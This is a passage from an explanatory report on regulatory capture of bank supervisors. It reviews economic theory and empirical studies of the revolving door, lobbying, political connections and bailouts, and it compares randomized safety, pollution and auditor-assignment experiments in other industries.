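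Some people in the industry draw the opposite lesson and want lighter rules so that banks can win the business back. Barr replies that non-banks might then take even more risk to compete. Lighter rules could bring some lending back to firms that examiners can inspect, but those firms would have less capital when the loans went bad.

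## How does an industry capture its regulator?

Regulatory capture means steering how rules are written or applied towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. If a regulator never writes a capital rule or doesn't enforce it, banks don't have to avoid it by setting up conduits, building risk models or finding buyers for their loans, as they have done with other capital rules. Capture doesn't require bribery. Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, distinguish it from corruption, in which officials abuse their office for private gain, often illegally.

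### Who has a reason to fight?

Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $200 million each and save 100 million people $20 each. In total, the firms would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $2 billion. But a firm that could block the rule by spending $50 million would still save $150 million, even if the other four firms paid nothing. A member of the public who spent an afternoon reading the proposal would probably give up more than $20 worth of time. A campaign for the rule could raise $100 million by collecting $1 from everyone who benefits, but most people wouldn't pay, because they would get their $20 anyway.

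The economist George Stigler built a general theory on this imbalance in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). According to ProMarket (2021), he took from Mancur Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organize better than scattered consumers. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but economists have linked it to the idea ever since.

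In Stigler's account, industries usually want the government to keep out competitors more than they want its money. American limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, and he reckoned that the oil industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. But refiners would have had to share the cash with every new firm. Railways also used regulation against trucks. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 if it served only one.

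Stigler's statistics are less persuasive than his examples. States allowed heavier trucks where trucks competed less with railways, as he expected. But they also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, as we would expect if officials simply wanted to protect the roads. He also used the size of 11 occupations and their concentration in cities to try to predict when states began to license them, and he admitted that the results weren't robust. His theory explains well why capture can happen, but he had much less evidence that most regulation comes from it.

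In 1976 Sam Peltzman extended the theory by giving customers some political weight. In his model, a politician sets an industry's price to win as much support as possible from firms and customers combined. Suppose a monopolist with no production costs makes the most profit at a price of 50, when it sells 50 units. If the politician cuts the price to 45, sales rise to 55 and profit falls only from 2,500 to 2,475, while customers save 250 on the units they were already buying. The politician loses very little support from the firm and gains some from customers, so the price ends up below the one the firm would choose. Each further cut of 5 reduces profit by more (the next two by 75 and 125), and the politician stops when another cut would lose as much support as it won.

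Even badly organized customers get something from regulation, so capture is a matter of degree. Rules can also help both the public and large firms. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports Peltzman's view that the Dodd-Frank Act, which aimed to make banks safer, created compliance costs that led many small banks to leave the business.

Stigler was mostly interested in rules that firms want. But capital requirements and examinations limit what existing banks can do, so capture in banking usually means weaker rules or gentler enforcement. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this "corrosive capture". The reasoning about concentrated and scattered interests applies equally well here.

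### Four channels of influence

The most obvious way to capture a regulator is to offer material rewards. Stigler wrote that an industry must offer a political party votes and resources, such as campaign money or jobs for party workers. An industry may also reward individual officials. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, went to prison for inflating the price of a $23.5 billion aircraft lease in a deal that favoured Boeing, which later hired her.

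Regulators also depend on the industry for information. To find out what a rule would cost, a regulator has to ask the firms, because they have the accounts. The firms may answer honestly and still tilt the decision if they supply 500 pages on the costs and nobody supplies anything similar on the benefits. Igan and Lambert argue that complicated rules make this worse, because officials then need more expert help and the public is less able to check it. American insurance commissioners told the Center for Public Integrity that they needed close relations with insurers because the industry is so complex (*Drinks, dinners, junkets and jobs*, 2016). Their national association pays for a small group of consumer advocates to attend its meetings as a counterweight.

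Career prospects can influence officials who would never take a bribe. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank in three years has a reason to consider what banks want in an employee. This is why people worry about the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees.

Regulators may come to see the world as the industry does. The law professor James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" and describes three ways it can happen. Regulators may identify with people in the industry as members of the same group, defer to them because they have higher status, or hear mostly from them because they move in the same social and professional circles. An examiner who has lunch with a bank's risk managers every week, and never meets anyone who lost a job in a banking crisis, could become more lenient even with no hope of reward.

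Cultural capture is plausible but very hard to prove, since a regulator may agree with a bank because it has absorbed the bank's outlook or because the bank is right.

### When is influence capture?

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a strict test for claims of capture, which people often make simply because they dislike a decision. Anyone who claims capture should define the public interest in a way that others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did something that plausibly caused a good part of it.

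On the evidence so far, the fall in examiners' "matters requiring attention" since 2024 doesn't meet this test for capture. It favours the banks, but that alone doesn't show that it harmed the public or that the banks caused it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where a rule still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it. Suppose the five firms get the safety rule halved, so that it costs them $500 million in total and saves the public $1 billion. The country loses half the original net gain, but repealing the rule would lose the rest. Now suppose the rule also keeps out competitors, which raises prices by $15 a person. The public then pays $1.5 billion for a benefit of $1 billion, so repeal starts to make sense.

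The Federal Reserve Bank of New York is a good case for the test because it examined itself. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what its supervisors should learn from the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed staff, who said supervisors were too deferential to the large banks and slow to follow up on problems. They also said that seeking consensus watered down decisions and that people were afraid to contradict their superiors. One said they saw capture set in within three weeks on the job.

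The confidential report became widely known in 2014, when journalists published it alongside secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a former examiner. Segarra said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about how Goldman Sachs handled conflicts of interest, and that the New York Fed had fired her for refusing. The New York Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her for poor performance.

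Beim's report is strong evidence of a deferential culture, since the staff had little reason to invent one. It easily meets the first part of the test, because supervisors are supposed to act on serious problems. The evidence for a shift is weaker, because the interviews took place after the crisis, when everyone knew which warnings had mattered, and the team had no less deferential office for comparison. On the third part, Beim's team found more fault with the Fed's own habits than with the banks' conduct. Supervisors at the San Francisco Fed were just as slow with Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, so part of the problem may be ordinary bureaucratic caution, which benefits banks even when they do nothing to cause it.

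### Does the revolving door make regulators lenient?

An official who wants a job in the industry could be lenient with possible employers. But the official could instead be strict, because bringing tough cases shows skill and firms in trouble pay well for people who understand the rules. Researchers have tested both predictions, and which one holds seems to depend on the job.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent later joined private law firms. As a group, these lawyers won larger damages in cases that involved damages, but were otherwise no tougher than their colleagues. The clearer difference was among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from a firm with a middling number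 of such cases to one in the top quarter went with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

The results might reflect ability, since the best lawyers could both win more and get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues tried to control for ability, and the results held. They also found some signs of leniency, for example among lawyers based in Washington who went on to specialist firms, but only in some outcomes. More importantly, they could study only cases the SEC had already brought, so they could not detect the easiest favour a lawyer can do a future client, which is to drop an investigation before anyone outside hears of it.

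Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 careers of bank regulators from a professional networking site. Slightly more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, and many more people joined the regulatory agencies. If leniency were the way to get a job in a bank, fewer regulators should have left at those times. "Inconsistent Regulators", by the same economists and Sumit Agarwal, had found that state examiners who gave harsher grades also left more often for private jobs.

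This is weak evidence against the idea that regulators simply trade leniency for jobs, because a bank that has just received a severe order needs someone who knows how to satisfy the regulator, and it may hire a former examiner whether that person was strict or lenient. Lucca and colleagues call their own test naive. They also warn that if regulators are hired for their experience with the rules, they have a reason to prefer complicated rules.

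Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that a financial firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6 percent, relative to its industry, on the day it announced it was hiring a former regulator as an executive. In the next quarter, its firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of the average, and its leverage fell too. They saw no such drop when a firm hired someone from an agency that didn't regulate it. They found little sign in public enforcement records that regulators treated firms more lightly in the two years before or after the hire.

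Former regulators may make firms safer, or firms may hire them after deciding, perhaps under pressure from a regulator, to take less risk. Shive and Forster lean towards the second explanation. Under either one, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms mostly hire regulators to get away with taking more risk. It is weaker evidence about systemic risk, because a bank can have a steadier share price and still own the same assets as every other bank.

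The evidence for leniency comes mainly from other kinds of regulator. American states regulate insurance through commissioners, who have wide discretion in judging whether an insurer has enough capital. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) found that 38 percent of commissioners went to work in the industry after leaving office, and that these commissioners had been more lenient. In the 2008 crisis, insurers in these commissioners' states overstated their capital by up to 10 percent. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) describes a similar result for patent examiners, who were more likely to get a job at a firm if they had granted it more patents.

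One likely reason for the difference is who hires these regulators next and how visible their work is. An SEC trial lawyer's next employer is usually a law firm, which wants someone who wins cases and can check court records to see who does. An insurance commissioner's next employer may be one of the insurers that benefited from the leniency, and outsiders can hardly tell when a commissioner has judged an insurer's accounts too generously. Bank examiners resemble the commissioners, since banks hire them and their work is mostly secret. The reassuring studies of bank regulators rely largely on public enforcement actions, so they could miss leniency in the private demands that examiners usually make first.

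Hiring former officials for their expertise can also cost the public money. Emery and Faccio studied 12,869 firms and found that the firms won more government contracts after hiring officials who had recently left an agency. They attribute this to the officials' knowledge rather than to earlier favours. But after such hires, the firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the price increases were larger.

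### Which remedies work?

Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before taking certain jobs, have the best evidence behind them. According to Emery and Faccio, Tenekedjieva found that oversight of insurers was stricter in states that restricted commissioners' moves into the industry. Some federal restrictions apply only above a certain salary, and Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found that federal employees' salaries cluster just below that threshold. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found the same pattern among congressional staff after a 2007 law restricted lobbying by those who earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary. People will apparently accept lower pay to avoid these restrictions, so a salary threshold is easy to dodge.

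Federal law already bars a bank's senior examiner from taking a job at that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. That wait may be too short to matter much. If the job pays $150,000 a year more and the examiner expects to keep it for ten years, waiting a year costs only a tenth of the gain. A longer wait would also make the examiner's contacts less useful. Emery and Faccio found no increase in contracts when firms hired officials who had left more than two years earlier. But the typical gap in that group was 14 years, so a two-year wait might not be enough.

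Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, PBS reported. The main objection is that good people would refuse to become regulators. Lucca and colleagues show that keeping staff is already difficult: about 88 percent of those who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. But Drexel LeBow, a business school, reports an estimate from the federal pay study that tighter restrictions would shrink the supply of staff by only 0.14 percent. That is an average across the government, and a lifetime ban could have a much larger effect on the supply of the few specialists banks most want to hire. A ban would also remove the incentive to be strict that the SEC lawyers seem to have had. Eckstein (2026) argues for rules that vary with the agency and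 the official's next job, which fits the mixed evidence better than a single ban.

Several regulators with overlapping powers can also help, as long as firms can't choose among them. Suppose each of two agencies has a 30 percent chance of missing a problem at a bank. If both examine the bank independently, the chance that both miss the problem is 9 percent. If the bank can choose its examiner, it will pick the more lenient one, and the chance of a miss will be at least 30 percent. The alternating state and federal examinations are close to the first arrangement. Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, was able to choose. In March 2007 it changed its bank's charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it oversaw. The Dodd-Frank Act later abolished that office.

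The case for the other remedies rests mostly on reasoning. Rotating examiners between banks should weaken friendships and shared assumptions, but a new examiner knows less about the bank and depends more on what its managers say. Higher pay would make industry jobs less attractive, and it would be cheap compared with a crisis. *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, in American Affairs, quotes the largest banks' trade association as counting over 5,000 examiners, so a raise of $50,000 each would cost about $250 million a year. Neither measure would do much about an examiner who sincerely shares the banks' outlook.

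Public records would make capture easier to detect, and Igan and Lambert recommend more openness about regulators' decisions. Publishing a bank's bad grade immediately could start a run on the bank, but a delay of several years would avoid most of that danger. Researchers could then compare examiners' findings with the changes they demanded and the jobs they took next.

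## Do lobbying and political connections buy lighter treatment?

American banks that lobby, or that have a powerful politician in their home state, receive fewer severe enforcement actions than similar banks without those advantages. Politically connected banks were also more likely to get government money during the 2008 crisis. It is harder to show that political influence caused these results, and harder still to show that it made the whole financial system more dangerous.

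Researchers can study lobbying because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires American lobbyists to report who pays them, how much, which issues they work on, and which agencies they contact. *Banks' Lobbying Determinants* (Gibson Brandon and Odabasioglu, 2021) reports that financial firms spent more than $9 billion on lobbying between 1998 and 2020. The cost is tiny for a large bank. Citigroup spent $5.47 million in all of 2016, about 0.03% of its revenue in the last quarter of that year alone.

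Lobbying records are incomplete. People who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying don't have to register, and researchers usually can't tell which banks belong to a trade association that lobbies for them. Some banks counted as non-lobbying therefore benefit from lobbying anyway, which would make the measured effect of lobbying too small.

### Votes on financial bills

Deniz Igan and Prachi Mishra studied 47 bills on financial regulation that Congress considered between 1999 and 2006. Igan and Lambert report that 16 percent of the bills to loosen the rules became law, while none of the bills to tighten them did. This difference alone is weak evidence about the effect of lobbying, since Congress may have preferred lighter rules anyway.

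Igan and Mishra studied legislators who changed sides, because a legislator's general beliefs can't easily explain a switch. Members of Congress often reintroduce failed proposals in new bills, so the same legislator may take a position on the same idea several times. A fairly large increase in lobbying on a bill (one standard deviation) was associated with a 3.7-percentage-point rise in the probability that a legislator switched towards deregulation. Lobbying by someone who had once worked for the legislator was associated with a 2.5-point rise.

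Igan and Mishra could not rule out that the lobbyists simply had good arguments. Lobbyists may also spend the most where they already expect legislators to switch positions. Compromise by the bills' sponsors is a less likely explanation, because legislators did not switch more often with each new version of a bill.

Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi found that during the mortgage boom of 2002 to 2007, campaign contributions from the mortgage industry increasingly predicted how members of Congress voted on housing bills. The share of subprime borrowers in a member's district also increasingly predicted votes, so politicians were responding to voters as well. The study covers only six bills, and Igan and Lambert consider the choice of bills ad hoc.

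The same three economists found that representatives who had received more money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for the bank rescue law of October 2008. The link was weaker among conservatives, perhaps because they objected to bailouts on principle. However, donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so the link doesn't prove that contributions changed votes.

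### The lenders that lobbied before 2008

Ameriquest, a large subprime lender, gave more than $20 million in political donations. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2007 that the company had played a big part in persuading legislators in New Jersey and Georgia to relax tough new lending laws. By then its borrowers were defaulting in large numbers.

*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) tested whether Ameriquest was typical by matching lobbying records with data on mortgage lending from 2000 to 2007. Lenders that lobbied more on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, expanded faster, and sold a faster-growing share of their loans to investors. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in the areas where these lenders had grown fastest.

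Shares of lenders that lobbied did unusually badly when the government rescued Bear Stearns and when Lehman Brothers failed, but unusually well when the government announced the general bailout. Investors may have expected these lenders to get help first. But any lender close to failure gains a lot from a rescue, whether or not it has political connections.

An earlier version of the study, *A Fistful of Dollars* (2009), reports that the findings held up in a comparison based on differences in state laws and in a check on whether the firms that lobbied were more aggressive in everything they did. If they were, lobbying on other subjects should also have been associated with risky mortgages.

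These checks make the result more convincing, but a lender that already planned to make risky mortgages had the most to lose from stricter rules, and so the most reason to lobby against them. Lobbying would then be partly a result of risk-taking rather than its cause. Igan and Lambert accept that some lenders may have sincerely underestimated the danger and lobbied to protect what they thought was good business.

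### Fewer formal orders

A Senate committee and a House committee oversee American bank regulators. Their chairmen decide which bills the committees take up and can call regulators to hearings, but they can't tell an examiner what to write. Papadimitri, Pasiouras and colleagues, in *Does Political Influence Distort Banking Regulation?*, asked whether banks in a chairman's home state get easier treatment. Lambert (2015), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, asked the same about banks that lobby.

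Both looked at severe actions against banks, such as cease-and-desist orders, formal written agreements and threats to end a bank's deposit insurance.

| | Papadimitri and colleagues | Lambert |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2000–2015 | 1999–2012 |
| Observations | 376,358, one per bank per quarter | 108,876, one per bank per year |
| Source of influence | Committee chairman from the bank's state | Bank or its parent company lobbies |
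| Share of observations with it | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Average chance of a severe action | 0.5% a quarter | About 2% a year |
| Estimated reduction | 0.1 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

The first study's figures imply roughly 20 severe actions per 1,000 banks in an ordinary year, and 16 if all the banks were in a chairman's state. The estimated effect of lobbying is proportionally about twice as large. That makes sense, because a lobbying bank argues its own case, while a chairman's influence covers every bank in the state.

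The chairman study has the better design. When a bank's senator becomes a chairman depends on elections and seniority rather than the bank's choice, so good management or private information can't easily explain the result. The effect remained when Papadimitri and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time, left out the largest banks and accounted for lobbying. They found no effect on lesser penalties, which are mostly against individuals.

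Its main weakness is that the chairmen came from only seven states. If the economy was doing well in two or three of those states while their politicians were in charge, regulators would have had less reason to act there. Papadimitri and colleagues controlled for differences in banks' reported capital, profits and assets, but those figures may miss what an examiner sees. They also found the effect mainly in years when the two chairmen were older than average. That could be because seniority brings influence, or because those years differed from the others in some other way.

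Lambert's banks chose to lobby, which makes other explanations harder to rule out. He compares lobbying banks with others of similar size, age and financial condition, and gets similar results when he leaves out the largest tenth of banks. He also uses a bank's distance from Washington and the number of offices it had in 1998, which should affect whether it lobbies but not otherwise affect how regulators treat it. That is hard to accept for the number of offices, because a bank with many offices may be more complicated to examine and more disruptive to punish.

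Banks whose lobbyists had held public jobs were 1.1 percentage points less likely to receive a severe action, compared with 0.8 for all lobbying banks. Former officials may be better at getting favours from old colleagues, or they may know better what information a regulator needs. The effects more than doubled during the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Regulators were also issuing more orders as the crisis spread, so well-connected banks had more orders to avoid.

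In 2018 Lambert published a revised version of the study that focused on the crisis and its aftermath. His summary for the Cato Institute, *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, puts the reduction at 44.7 percent. Each additional year of lobbying experience was associated with an 11.4 percent lower chance of a severe action.

These two studies, like those of the revolving door, don't cover examiners' private demands. A regulator who didn't want to issue a public order could have negotiated a secret memorandum instead, and a strict memorandum might have fixed the problem just as well. The studies are good evidence that politically favoured banks avoided public orders, but weaker evidence that examiners left them alone.

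### Who got the money?

In late 2008 the US Treasury began buying shares in banks through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). OneUnited, a struggling Boston bank, received $12 million that December. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that one apparent factor was the intervention of Barney Frank, a Massachusetts congressman who chaired the House committee that oversees bank regulators.

Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura compared many firms, since one case can't show whether the bank would have got the money anyway. They found in 2012 that politically connected firms were more likely to receive TARP money than similar firms without connections. The amounts also rose with banks' lobbying spending and political contributions. Benjamin Blau, Tyler Brough and Diana Thomas found that politically active firms got more support and got it sooner.

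The government's investments in connected firms performed worse than its investments in others, which suggests that officials were not using their knowledge of connected firms to find the best banks. This is a slightly unfair test of a rescue, though, because a government trying to stop a panic should help the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and those may not have the best prospects.

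Sales of failed banks allow a cleaner comparison because the FDIC receives several bids for the same bank. Igan, Lambert and two co-authors studied the FDIC's auctions from 2007 to 2014. Bidders that lobbied banking regulators were 26.4 percentage points more likely to win. By comparing the winning bids with the alternatives, they estimated that lobbying cost the deposit insurance fund $7.4 billion, or 16.4 percent of its losses on the failed banks.

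Buyers that lobbied ran the banks less efficiently afterwards than other buyers did. This is evidence against the possibility that they used their lobbyists to explain why they were the best buyers, even at a lower price.

Evidence from other countries and industries is similar. In a 2006 study of corporate bailouts across countries, Mara Faccio, Ronald Masulis and John McConnell found that governments were more likely to rescue distressed firms that had political connections. Among the rescued firms, the connected ones performed worse afterward.

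Duchin and Sosyura then reported in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2014) that banks made riskier loans and moved into riskier securities after receiving government capital. A bank can do this without changing its capital ratio, because fixed risk weights are often the same for shaky and sound borrowers.

Moral hazard theory predicts this, but it applies to banks that received help whether or not they had political connections. Connections matter here mainly because they influence which banks get help.

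### Are there innocent explanations?

A regulator knows less about a bank than its managers do. If examiners are about to issue an order because they have misread a loan portfolio, a lobbyist who explains the loans accurately can prevent a pointless order and leave the regulator more time for banks that need attention. If lobbying works this way, fewer enforcement actions against lobbying banks would be a sign of better supervision.

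Lambert tested this by looking at how the banks performed. If lobbying mainly corrected mistakes, lobbying banks should have done at least as well as others without taking extra risk. In the 2018 version, lobbying was associated with 12 percent higher default risk and almost 50 percent lower return on assets. Lobbying banks had also expanded more aggressively before the crisis and ended up with more bad loans. They did worse even when regulators faced more uncertainty, which is when honest information should be most useful.

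These results are strong evidence against the idea that lobbying banks were mostly sound banks that regulators had misunderstood. But as Lambert acknowledges, they don't completely rule out the information defence. A manager can give a regulator accurate information and still make bad loans. Regulators could also have been right to hold back at the time, even if the loans later went bad in an unusually severe recession.

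Gibson Brandon and Odabasioglu studied American bank holding companies, the companies that own banks, from 2001 to 2019. They found that less creditworthy companies were more likely to lobby, which counts against another possibility, that safer banks lobby more. Larger companies and those that had expanded beyond traditional banking were also more likely to lobby.

If weak banks lobby more, lobbying banks should receive more enforcement actions than other banks, which makes Lambert's finding that they receive fewer more striking. But their higher risk could then be the reason they lobby rather than a result of it, which weakens another of his findings. Lambert replies that profitability fell only after banks began to lobby, and that earlier performance did not explain the decision. This timing evidence is useful, though managers may see trouble coming well before it appears in the accounts.

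Connected banks might also be better run. The best support for this comes from outside the United States. Matías Braun and Claudio Raddatz studied banks in many countries and found that those with former senior politicians as directors were larger and more profitable than others, despite having less leverage and taking less risk.

Braun and Raddatz nevertheless suspect favouritism, because a bank could earn more with less risk if the government protected it from competitors or treated it gently. But a well-run bank may also find it easier to recruit a former minister. Their results conflict with Lambert's on both profit and risk, so political ties may not all have the same effect. A board seat may reward a politician for past favours, while a weak bank may hire a lobbyist because it needs help.

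The chairman study largely avoids these objections and finds a smaller effect than Lambert does. His estimate may be too large, partly because of differences between lobbying and non-lobbying banks that he couldn't measure.

### When creditors expect a rescue

Political influence can make a bank more stable even if regulators never favour it. In *Bank Lobbying as a Financial Safety Net* (2018; revised version published in a finance journal in 2024), Asai argues that creditors see lobbying as a sign that the government may rescue a bank. Using post-crisis American data, Asai estimates that lobbying makes a run less likely at a bank whose survival depends on what its creditors expect each other to do.

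Suppose a lender can take $100 out of a bank today or leave it there and receive $104 next year. If the lender leaves it there, other lenders run, and nobody rescues the bank, the lender will get back only $60. The lender thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a run.

- If the chance of a rescue in a run is 50 percent, there is a 10 percent chance of losing out. Staying is worth $99.60 on average, so the lender leaves.
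- If the chance of a rescue is 60 percent, the chance of losing out falls to 8 percent. Staying is worth $100.48, so the lender stays.

A small shift in the expected chance of a rescue is enough to change the lender's decision. Other lenders can make the same calculation, and if they expect each other to stay, the run may never start. The bank is safer and more valuable, although its loans are as risky as before.

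The public gains too if the bank is sound and the run would have been only a panic, because the bank doesn't have to sell assets in a fire sale or cut lending. But the expectation of a rescue creates moral hazard, since creditors may keep lending cheaply to a bank that is taking larger risks at taxpayers' expense. A well-run bank that doesn't lobby may have to pay more for its funding.

Deposit insurance creates a similar problem, but it has published limits and banks pay premiums for it. A rescue that depends on political influence has no set limits or premiums, and it may not come when creditors most need it if the government changes or voters turn against bailouts. Asai's simulations suggest that the effect of lobbying depends on how the government responds to a crisis.

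### One bank's favour and everyone's risk

Most of these studies compare favoured banks with other banks, so, like natural experiments, they measure a gap that can grow even if total enforcement stays the same. For example, regulators might drop an order against a lobbying bank and issue one against another bank instead. Lambert suggests that something like this happens in a crisis, when regulators face many troubled banks and may avoid the ones that would be hard to fight.

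The chairman study also has limited relevance to systemic risk. Papadimitri and colleagues found a clear effect only for banks that operated in a single state, and one such bank can usually fail without bringing down others. Many such failures together can still be costly, as the thrift failures of the 1980s were. Lambert's evidence is more relevant to systemic risk because the banks that lobby tend to be large, but his main measure of risk is the Z-score, which doesn't capture the damage a bank's failure would do to others.

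Lobbying over rules has the opposite problem, because when Congress rejects a stricter mortgage law, lenders that never lobbied can make riskier loans too. Comparing lenders that lobbied with those that didn't will miss this damage, which could be the larger part of the total. Igan and Mishra study legislative votes, which is the right stage for detecting it, but they measure what legislators did, not what happened to the banks.

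The mortgage study comes closest to measuring systemic risk. Many of the lenders that lobbied were large and were quickly expanding the same kind of lending. Igan and colleagues conclude that politically active lenders contributed to the risks that led to the crisis. That is plausible, but the study doesn't estimate how much smaller the crisis would have been without their lobbying. Lenders that didn't lobby, borrowers and investors also believed that house prices would keep rising.

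## What does regulation achieve in other dangerous industries?

Some safety and pollution agencies have chosen at random which factories to inspect, which bank regulators don't do with banks. These trials show that inspections can reduce harm without detectable job losses. They also show that the results depend heavily on which firms the inspectors visit and who pays the people doing the checking.

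### Inspections chosen by lot

Many inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) follow a recent accident or complaint, according to the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), so inspected workplaces differ from uninspected ones. Suppose a factory averages 10 injuries a year, has 20 in a bad year, gets an inspection, and goes back to 10. The inspection will appear to have halved its injuries even if it had no effect.

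California's safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which removes this problem. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival.

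Serious injuries probably became rarer or less severe at inspected firms, because the average cost per reported injury fell by about 19 percent (0.74 ÷ 0.91 = 0.81). If these firms had just reported fewer injuries, they would mostly have hidden small ones, and the average cost of those they still reported would have risen.

The same economists later studied a federal programme aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In 2023 they reported that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9 percent. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where inspections were likely to help most.

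These comparisons leave out any effect on firms that inspectors never visit. Matthew Johnson measured one such effect by studying the press releases OSHA issued when a penalty exceeded a certain amount. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer rules. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as one press release. Bank examiners mostly give up this benefit because their grades and most of their demands are secret.

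### Why extra visits did little in Gujarat

Gujarat, in western India, has strict pollution limits but also some of the country's most polluted industrial areas. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board can close a factory or have its electricity cut off, but it has too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules require.

Researchers and the board tested this on 960 plants. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, they randomly chose 481 plants for about three extra visits a year, with one guaranteed in the first quarter and a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The board could not choose which of these plants got the extra visits. At the other 479 plants, inspections continued as before. The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections.

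Compliance rose only slightly. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) think the extra inspectors went to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters, and the board was unlikely to punish a plant severely unless it was far above the limit.

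Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection assigned by the board reduces pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. The estimate comes from a model of the board's behaviour, fitted to data from the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had a weak effect. They also found that the board had poor information about which plants were dirty, and that better monitoring would reduce pollution further.

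Random inspections worked in California but hardly worked in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the Californian inspections went to dangerous industries, where inspectors could expect to find something worth fixing, while the board in Gujarat was already visiting the worst plants often. The result also gives some support to letting bank examiners decide where to look. It is less informative about letting them decide what to do about the problems they find, which was the supervisors' weakness at Silicon Valley Bank.

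### Auditors chosen by the firms they audit

Gujarat also had private auditors. In 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

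The court had foreseen the danger, so auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But an auditor who reported a violation might still lose the customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

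The economists randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new arrangements for two years.

- A random draw decided which auditor a plant had to use.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
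- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants that were still choosing their own auditors, so the economists could compare the reports with actual pollution in both groups. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of it.

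| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks showed that 59 percent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

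Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants it was assigned to than at plants that hired it. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

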